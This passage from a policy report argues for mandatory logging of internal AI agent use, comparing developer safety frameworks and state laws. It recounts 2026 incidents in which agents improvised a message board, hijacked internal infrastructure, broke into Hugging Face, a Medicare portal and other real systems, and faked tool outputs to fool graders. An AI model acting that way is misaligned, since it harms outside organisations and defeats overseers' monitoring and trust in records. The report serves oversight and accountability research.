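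Many of the people who know most about internal agents also work in California. They can probably use the tool, but the directive works through member states' laws, and it is doubtful that those laws would give much protection to someone dismissed in California by an American employer.

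## Do developers' own safety frameworks require logs of internal use?

Neither OpenAI nor Meta promises in its published safety framework to log what internal agents do, and neither sets a period for keeping such logs. By November 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. But it announced this in a blog post, and it could narrow the coverage without breaking a promise in the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties.

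A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The Code of Practice requires signatories to have one, and California requires large developers to publish one and follow it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that rules for frontier AI focus mainly on systems that companies offer to outside users, because outsiders can see and examine those more easily. A company knows about its internal agents long before a regulator does and could promise to log them without waiting for a change in the law.

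### What OpenAI and Meta promise

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its duties under California law and the Code. Meta, which has not signed the Code, issued the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. The table compares the two 2026 documents.

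| Question | OpenAI, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal deployment? | "in some cases", for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Yes; Meta will "regularly assess" catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Does it promise a record of internal agents' activity? | Silent; gives "detailed logging" as an example of how it controls access to unreleased weights | Silent; reports on internal use will rely partly on "monitoring" |
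| Does it set a retention period for such records? | Silent | Silent |
| Does it give outsiders access? | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Authorities get a summary of internal-use assessments "as appropriate" |

OpenAI does not explain which internal cases its commitment covers. It would presumably cover an agent that switched off its own monitor, since that agent would have circumvented oversight. But OpenAI commits to assessing and reducing that risk, not to keeping logs. OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and its approval can extend to internal use. That document would show what the company expected of the model at the time of approval, but not what an agent did later.

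Like serious incident reporting under the Code, the framework's incident procedure does not ensure that the agent's transcript still exists when an investigation starts. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then investigates the root cause and, if it must report the incident, gathers relevant information from the investigation.

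The logging of access to weights is more useful, although it covers only one of the things an agent might do.

OpenAI's governance framework contains no logging rule, but it also serves as the public summary of a fuller framework that the company keeps under the Code. The full version may contain such a rule, but only the AI Office, not the public, could read it. The rule would therefore be of little use to researchers, journalists and most of OpenAI's own customers.

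OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. The Decoder explains that under the 2025 version, models with "Critical" capabilities need safeguards while they are still in development. OpenAI's management makes the final decision on whether those safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal deployment but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. Logs could be one of the safeguards, but the company can choose others.

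Meta is more explicit about loss of control. It expects the risk to be about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind, and it plans for people losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor its behaviour while it runs. In one scenario for the loss of monitoring, an AI disables or corrupts its monitors. Meta tests whether a model can do this. To find out whether a model has done it, the company would need records of the model's real work that the model could not alter, and the framework does not promise any.

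Elsewhere, Meta says its staff review agents' transcripts during evaluations to check whether an agent failed for a trivial reason, and it lists logging as a possible safeguard against customers who misuse a model for cyberattacks. So the company can record agents' activity and knows how such records can be used.

Meta's definition of loss of control is also narrower than the Code's. It requires that people have lost the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a system and have no feasible way to regain it. If an agent ignored every instruction for two hours until an engineer disconnected its server, the episode could be evidence under the Code that people could not *reliably* control the model. It would not meet Meta's definition, because the engineer could still shut the agent down, although the company might still treat it as a warning about its monitoring.

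The most promising part of Meta's framework is its internal-use risk report, which Meta says will describe evidence of risk from internal use, drawing particularly on monitoring and on evaluations designed for internal deployment. The report could therefore cover a model that the company never releases, which the Code's Model Report does not. A report based on monitoring also requires some kind of record, but this could be anything from a monthly count of alerts to a full set of transcripts. The authorities would receive only a summary of the assessment.

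Meta also publishes a preparedness report when it releases a frontier model, and promises to include risks it observed during earlier internal deployment. If an agent disabled a monitor during that deployment, the incident should appear in the report on that model, provided Meta judged it to be evidence of risk. The report gives the public a little more information than the authorities' summary does, but only after release, and Meta may redact trade secrets.

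METR (2025) published a template for developers' safety frameworks with separate headings for internal-use risk reports and record keeping. Meta's framework includes such reports but has no section on record keeping, and OpenAI's governance framework has neither.

Several companies have instead added thresholds for AI research. A model reaches one of these, quoted by Pistillo, when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Meta's depends partly on whether a model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. These thresholds mark when a company should take more care, but they do not create a record of the research that the model's agents carry out before or after the model crosses them.

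### What companies say they record

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from public materials that AI companies largely did not monitor their internal use of AI. His essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, published in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, argued that companies should at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying. Adler expected that more capable models would soon need controls that could intervene while they were working. Pistillo dates the essay to January 2026, but the newsletter already listed it in 2025.

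He compared AI companies to laboratories that test new pathogens, because their models write some of the security code meant to contain those models. A fault in internal use could therefore weaken the barrier between the company and everyone else. A car manufacturer, by contrast, can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians outside.

Adler also proposed that outsiders should assume a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models, unless the company specifically says otherwise. This is a sensible rule for a regulator deciding what to ask about. It is weaker as evidence of what companies log, since a company may log its agents and not disclose it for security reasons.

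OpenAI's disclosures later confirmed part of his suspicion. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had already been monitoring internal coding agents and long-running sessions. It had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. But it had not monitored every training run that involved tools, or every such use of a trained model.

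The company then extended the coverage in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the position in November.

| Date | What OpenAI said it monitored | What this left out or open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes of summer 2026 | Internal coding agents and long-running sessions, with a focus on frontier models | Some training runs and other uses with tools |
| 18 August 2026 | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model; all use of its Astra model with tools | Other uses of models less capable than Astra, which this new requirement did not cover |
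| 18 November 2026 | "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools | Possibly internal use without tools; no percentage given |

The coverage in November is close to what Adler asked for, at least for agents. It may still exclude an employee's request for a model without tools to summarise a document, but that model cannot stop a monitor or copy a file. A more important uncertainty is how OpenAI would classify an agent that helps to design the next model. OpenAI separates "internal deployment", in which employees use models for practical work, from "research", in which it trains, tests and uses them in closed environments, and the agent might belong to either. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs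 and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Other research use could go unmonitored unless it involves a model under the stricter August rule.

OpenAI says that the monitoring examines an agent's tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity, which are the main contents of a transcript. However, a company can examine a transcript and then delete it, and OpenAI's posts set no retention period.

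Some evidence suggests that OpenAI keeps transcripts for a while. Business Today reports that the company replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack to test its new safeguards. In July, OpenAI described a similar test on a small set of internal deployments in which a model had earlier taken misaligned actions. It had also made it easier for employees to review what the agent had done in their long-running sessions.

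All the replayed activity came from cases that OpenAI had already recognised as bad, which a company has an obvious reason to keep. It is less clear what happens to records of routine coding sessions. An investigator would have to search those records for evidence of a model that had successfully deceived its overseers.

A company that can afford to monitor all its agents can probably also afford to keep their transcripts for some months, so cost does not explain why the frameworks don't cover retention. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely between tasks. Most of that extra computing power is presumably used by other AI systems to read and assess the activity, and storing the text should cost much less. Privacy and the risk of theft are better reasons for deleting transcripts.

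Anthropic's figures for its most-used internal platform raise the same problem. To review the transcripts that its monitoring flags, the company has to keep them at least until the review. But the figures do not show how long it keeps unflagged transcripts, or what share of its total internal use runs on that platform.

Outsiders have begun to examine some of these practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or evaluate AI models. They will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The pilot has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

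An assessor on site could ask for the transcript of a randomly chosen run from six months earlier. If staff could not produce it, the assessor would learn more about retention than they could from the company's posts. But OpenAI set up this pilot and could end it or narrow its scope. A regulator would not gain a right to evidence just because the assessors had seen it.

### Commitments that companies rewrite

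Even if a company promised in writing to log its internal agents, it could drop the promise whenever it wanted. Meta's change log shows how much can change in one revision. In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, the measure for a model at the critical threshold was "Stop". The second version changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue if it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. At the next threshold down, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

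The same revision added loss of control as a risk and introduced the reports on internal use, so not every revision weakens a framework. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a clearer case of weakening, because it dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that can withdraw such a prominent pledge can also shorten a retention period from a year to a month.

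OpenAI's frameworks show how outside rules can add to a developer's own commitments. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its governance framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and the Code. The company still calls its approach to the risk exploratory, but the risk is now covered in a document with legal consequences. A logging duty in the Code could similarly lead developers to cover logs of internal use in such documents.

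OpenAI may yet add its new practice to its Preparedness Framework, which it has long called "a living document". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way because models were reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly drafted in 2023. OpenAI said the revision would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. If it also committed OpenAI to the practice for "all internal deployments that use tools" and set a retention period, the framework would cover most of the questions in the first table.

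### The legal force of frameworks in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

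As Pistillo notes, the act expressly requires a developer's framework to address assessing and managing catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of its frontier models. One example the act gives is a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only for that example, and only "in some cases". This looks narrower than the act, although one sentence in a framework may understate what the company does.

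SB 53 requires a developer to honor any promise in its framework to keep logs, but it does not require the developer to make one. A developer that promised to keep its agents' transcripts for a year would break the law by deleting them after a month, while a competitor that promised nothing could delete its transcripts immediately. This gives cautious developers a reason to leave specific commitments out of their frameworks and describe good practice in blog posts instead. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

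Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The office may therefore receive regular information about a model that is never released, which the EU's Code does not provide for. But it receives only summaries of assessments, and if the developer kept no logs, those summaries would rest on tests and on what its employees happened to notice.

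In one respect, SB 53's rules on critical safety incidents suit loss of control better than the EU's rules on serious incidents. Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve death, injury or other harm, but a developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that secretly stopped its monitor in March might therefore be reportable in California even if the EU treated the event as a near miss.

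The developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As in the EU, the deadline runs from discovery, so the provision would work much better alongside a logging duty.

SB 53 does not require developers to keep logs of internal use. Its retention rule covers information that a developer redacts from its published documents, which it must keep unredacted for five years. California could recover a paragraph redacted from a 2026 safety report in 2030, but the transcripts behind it might have been deleted within weeks.

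New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further on records than California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Lawmakers then agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. Even the original duty covered only tests, so it would not have produced an event log of an agent's everyday work.

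Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits could improve record keeping indirectly, because a company that must prove it followed its own procedures has a reason to keep the evidence. The size of this effect depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checked a developer against a framework like Meta's could ask for the developer's internal-use assessments and the monitoring behind them. But a developer that deleted its agents' transcripts after a week would not have broken any commitment in that framework, so the auditor might have no grounds to object.

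## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the records that exist?

The developers in the best-documented incidents of 2026 had detailed records of what their agents did, but they mostly read those records late, after an alert or another company's disclosure prompted them. People outside the companies saw only what a developer or a victim chose to share.

Three of the cases have detailed public accounts: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a series of break-ins by Anthropic's models, and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. Much less is public about a fourth case, which involved Google. All four happened while the companies were testing their models.

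### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and they coordinated on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the first message on the board to 12 May.

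The company had several chances to notice. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days later.

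OpenAI therefore had a record of the problem two weeks before the attack. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to see warning signs and to act on them. OpenAI extended its monitoring to such test runs after the attack. It estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If it is right, there were already warning signs in the agents' activity, but no person or program detected them in time.

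It took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face to connect the agents to the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to an outside storage account that the agents had used, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among its files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

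These dates support what people familiar with the investigation had said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*: OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. Hugging Face also published its own post-mortem, which gave outsiders an account that OpenAI did not control. Fortune (2026) treated the post-mortem as evidence for OpenAI's claim that the agents were only trying to solve their test.

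OpenAI's response also changed some of the evidence. The company preserved the files on the outside account before removing them, but it wiped and reinstalled the computers it knew the agents had compromised. This was sensible security practice, but it can destroy traces unless somebody copies the disks first. Article 73 addresses that risk only for high-risk systems.

### What METR's investigators received

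OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed outside study of a developer's internal records so far, and it relies on two sets of data.

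The first was a copy of the storage the agents used as their main message board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix the agents gave their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and the investigators estimated that the remainder held a few thousand more. Together, these give the figure of over 70,000 messages and files.

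The second set contained about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping batch of 1,196, which it found by searching the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's location. The size of the later batch matches the investigators' count of roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

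Both counts depend on data that OpenAI selected and exported, because the investigators could not search its systems themselves. They could still test whether the transcripts were complete, because two different systems had recorded the same events. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

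The transcripts had several defects:

- They gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate these, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.
- Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agent's working environment had reset and erased it. An unknown share broke off early.
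- At least 96, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked.

The faked entries matter most for a logging duty, because a retention period cannot correct an entry that was false when the system recorded it. In one transcript an agent appears to run a command that should return the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", because a hidden process had run a different command. In the reasoning that the investigators read, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. The fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the steps to set them up were visible in the transcript, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones.

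METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had handed over, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own report. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if the monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI meant only its training runs, but readers cannot tell from the two reports whether either is the case. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

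The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the computers that stored the board. The investigators saw no successful deletion and thought material changes unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

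The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not face that pressure.

The transcripts were also hard to read because many were millions of tokens long. The team therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and the team could not rule out deliberate deception.

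Six days was also too short to answer some questions. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months. Investigators would need records of those runs, which may have taken place long before the incident.

### Anthropic's search of stored tests

Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored transcripts, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These systems belonged to three organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April.

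The transcripts included the models' reasoning, so Anthropic could report how each model had interpreted its situation. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system it was attacking as real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A log of commands would have shown that the newer model stopped, but not its reason for stopping.

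Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. In one incident, a malicious software package that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it automatically. That incident therefore left traces outside the company, but Anthropic learned of it from its own transcripts.

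An outside contractor, Irregular, provided the test environments. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week and said it was discussing a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. Until such a review is published, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the other 141,000 runs contain no similar break-in.

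### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

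OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived, and Australia announced the breach on 24 September.

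The email briefly described how the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered "supporting evidence". Services Australia independently confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days. But to check what the agent had taken, it would have needed either OpenAI's transcript or its own server logs from June.

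At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

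### Google's test in May

*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also left a test environment and accessed real external systems. An outside contractor ran the test in May, and Google confirmed the events in September. It is unclear who held the logs.

In an arrangement like this, the evidence is probably split between the developer and the contractor. The developer can record what the model received and wrote, while the contractor's computers record the commands and network connections. Either company could delete its part before the other knew there was something to investigate. The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 applies to the model's provider, so its access to the contractor's logs might depend on what the two companies had agreed.

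### How long the records had to last

The table counts days from the start of each breach. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Incident | Breach | Developer recognised it | Developer told the victim | Developer or victim told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days), after the victim had found it | 16 July (5 days) |
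| Anthropic's earliest | April | 24 July (85–114 days) | 27 July (88–117 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September (93–152 days) |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the American date of the access, 18 June. From 18 June to the Australian date of the email is 84 days.

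Every delay in the table is shorter than the six-month minimum for high-risk systems' logs. If that rule had covered these tests, the records would still have existed when the developers looked for them. A policy of deleting unflagged transcripts after 30 days could have erased the transcript of the Medicare breach on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. It would have erased Anthropic's April transcripts by the end of May.

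Keeping records for six months would be less adequate for the work that follows an incident's discovery. For the Medicare breach, that period ends on 19 December 2026, while Australia is still considering new legislation for 2027. A company would presumably keep the transcript of a known incident for longer, but it might not keep the ordinary runs needed for comparison.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's wider review included tests from as early as November 2025, so by October 2026 the company had kept at least some records for more than ten months. A rule requiring records to be kept for only six months would have let it delete everything from before April.

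The table also understates how long incidents can stay hidden. It cannot yet include a 2026 breach that takes two years to discover, and it may never include one whose records have already been deleted.

### Which EU duty would have required the logs?

No EU duty clearly required anyone to keep the transcripts in any of these cases. Article 12 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because neither a test of hacking skill nor research into medical spending is a high-risk use. The exemption for testing before release might put some of the runs outside the Act altogether.

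For the Hugging Face incident, the closest match is the Code of Practice's security measures, which call for intrusion detection on a developer's networks. These could account for alerts like the one on 27 June, but would not account for the 1,300 transcripts or the copy of the message board. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model responsible for most of the attack, so that model would not have needed a Model Report either.

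The Code's rule on samples from evaluations fits Anthropic's case better, but five random samples would have been very unlikely to expose the break-ins. If all 141,006 runs had belonged to one evaluation, the chance of the samples including any of the six runs with a break-in would have been about 0.02%. The same rule could apply to a Gemini model that Google placed on the market, no matter who ran the test.

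In the Medicare case, the model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU. If the agent had breached a European portal and the breach had been reportable, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on or before 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The report would still have depended on a transcript from June that OpenAI had kept without any duty to do so.

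### If there had been no outside victim

The agents' takeover of Artifactory in late June is close to such a case. They created administrator accounts and ran their own commands on an OpenAI system. Staff found out, repaired the system, told the software's developer about the flaw and restarted the tests. The public learned of the takeover in August, as background to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, people outside OpenAI would probably have learned only that Artifactory had a security flaw.

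Anthropic found its incidents by searching, so it could have found harmless ones just as easily. But it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, which followed the discovery of a victim. Anthropic's post also covers only runs that ended in a break-in. It leaves out how many others reached the internet without doing harm, although those runs would also show how well the test environments contained the models.

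The agency had not noticed the Medicare breach, which shows that even having a victim may not be enough to bring an incident to light. Before the breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the agent had given up then, OpenAI would have had much less reason to tell anyone about one unsuccessful run among billions. Too little is public about the Google case to draw a conclusion.

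### How much the cases prove

One could conclude from these incidents that a logging duty is unnecessary, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had extensive records to search even though no law made them keep that much. OpenAI had billions of runs to search. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and, the company says, costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

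On this view, the money should go into reading records sooner, and one later case supports that. Kwon said real-time monitoring of tests had let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The comparable delay for the Medicare portal was 83 days. A duty to make and keep logs would not have shortened that delay unless someone also had to examine them.

The opposite conclusion rests on what outsiders received. Services Australia got a short email and an offer of more information. METR's team had far better access, but OpenAI chose the dates, the questions and the data, and could edit the result. Anthropic's readers got a blog post and the promise of one transcript. Only Hugging Face had independent evidence, because it had been attacked and had noticed the attack.

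The second argument is stronger for outsiders who have to rely on the records. The first shows that leading developers can keep transcripts on this scale, but its evidence comes from tests and training, where a company needs the transcripts anyway to score and improve its models. A company has less reason to keep transcripts of months of routine work by coding agents, and these incidents provide no evidence that developers do.

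The cases are also a selected sample. A developer that kept no transcripts could not have carried out a search like Anthropic's and would have had little to disclose, so known incidents probably make the industry's record keeping look better than it is. Even for OpenAI, public information is incomplete. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face is the most severe it has identified, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. But its review will take months, and outsiders would need the underlying records to check that ranking.

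## What would a logging duty for internal AI use require, and what speaks against it?

A logging duty for internal AI use would have to specify which models and tasks it covers, what the developer records, how long it keeps the records, who holds them and who may read them. Storing the text that agents write would cost a large developer very little. Theft of the logs and staff privacy are more serious concerns, but they mainly affect who should hold and read the logs. Liability law would not replace a logging duty, because many signs of lost control over AI injure nobody.

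### What researchers have proposed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, which investigators could later use to trace the cause of a harm. It counts an agent as deployed even if only the organisation that built it uses it, so the idea covers internal use. The paper does not recommend introducing such logs immediately, and calls for more work on the harm that logging itself might do.

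Later proposals on internal deployment rely more on reports and evaluations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., April 2025) among the works that call for regular reporting and for third-party evaluations or oversight bodies. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) recommends expanded evaluations to give the US government a better view of companies' internal systems, but evaluations cannot replace records of past runs.

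Charnock's team propose that developers answer a set of questions every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The questions include how long agents run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and which safeguards, such as interaction logging, are in place. A developer could answer the safeguards question by saying that it logs nothing. The team also accept that outsiders may find such reports hard to verify, and logs are among the records outsiders would use to check them.

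Evaluators who work inside a company can check more. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. To check past events, such evaluators still depend on the records the company has kept.

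### Which models, and which work

Every choice has a light and a demanding version.

| Choice | Light version | Demanding version | What the light version would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreleased models above a computing threshold | Any model with systemic risk whose agents can change code, weights, permissions or monitoring | A released model doing the same work |
| Events | Commands, times and accounts | Full transcripts, with approvals and stop orders | Why the agent acted, and whether anyone could have stopped it |
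| Retention | Six months | Two years or more | Sabotage that appears only in a later model |
| Holder | The developer | The developer, with proof of the log's contents lodged outside | Changes the developer makes afterwards |
| Reader | The regulator, after an incident | The regulator or an approved assessor, also at random | Deception that nobody noticed |

The simplest rule would require companies to log all internal use of frontier models, as Steven Adler's essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes. This would cover even an engineer asking a chatbot to improve a birthday speech. Limiting the duty to unreleased models would be too narrow, since a model that customers already use can also rewrite its developer's training code.

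Charnock's team instead define internally deployed models by the work they do. Their definition covers models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use the same model. A logging duty could combine this definition with the AI Act's class of models with systemic risk and apply whenever an agent built on such a model can change something that matters. Internal systems can change continuously through further training, so a duty tied to a named version would soon be out of date. Tying the duty to an agent's permissions would also avoid this problem.

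### What to record

Chan's team suggest separate logs for an agent's tool use, internal reasoning and memory, and for changes to the agent itself, such as updates to its weights. A developer could record everything or only actions above a certain significance. The second option saves space but could miss a dangerous action that the agent made look routine.

Agents also start other agents. If the log does not link each new agent to the one that started it, an investigator may find a harmful command but not the instruction behind it. The companies that provide an agent's tools can also keep logs. For internal agents, an investigator could then get a second copy from a cloud supplier that the developer does not control.

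A logging duty must also explicitly require developers to keep what they record. Chan and colleagues point out that real-time monitoring does not require storage. Some cloud providers sold language models to business customers with a promise to keep no logs, though Google's version of that promise in 2024 allowed it to keep them for 72 hours.

### How long, and how much storage

The breaches of 2026 came to light within about five months, which would favour keeping logs for six months to a year. Logs of work on successor models need to be kept longer, because if an agent tampered with training data in January 2027, the effect might not appear until customers used the finished model in 2028. For agents that help build a model, the retention period could therefore run until some time after the developer retires that model. New York's legislature passed a rule of this type for safety tests before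 it amended the RAISE Act.

For a rough estimate of how much text this involves, suppose that each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform writes 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second without pause, and that each token takes 4 bytes.

- 30,000 × 50 × 4 bytes = 6 megabytes a second
- 6 megabytes × 86,400 seconds = about 518 gigabytes a day
- 518 gigabytes × 183 days = about 95 terabytes in six months

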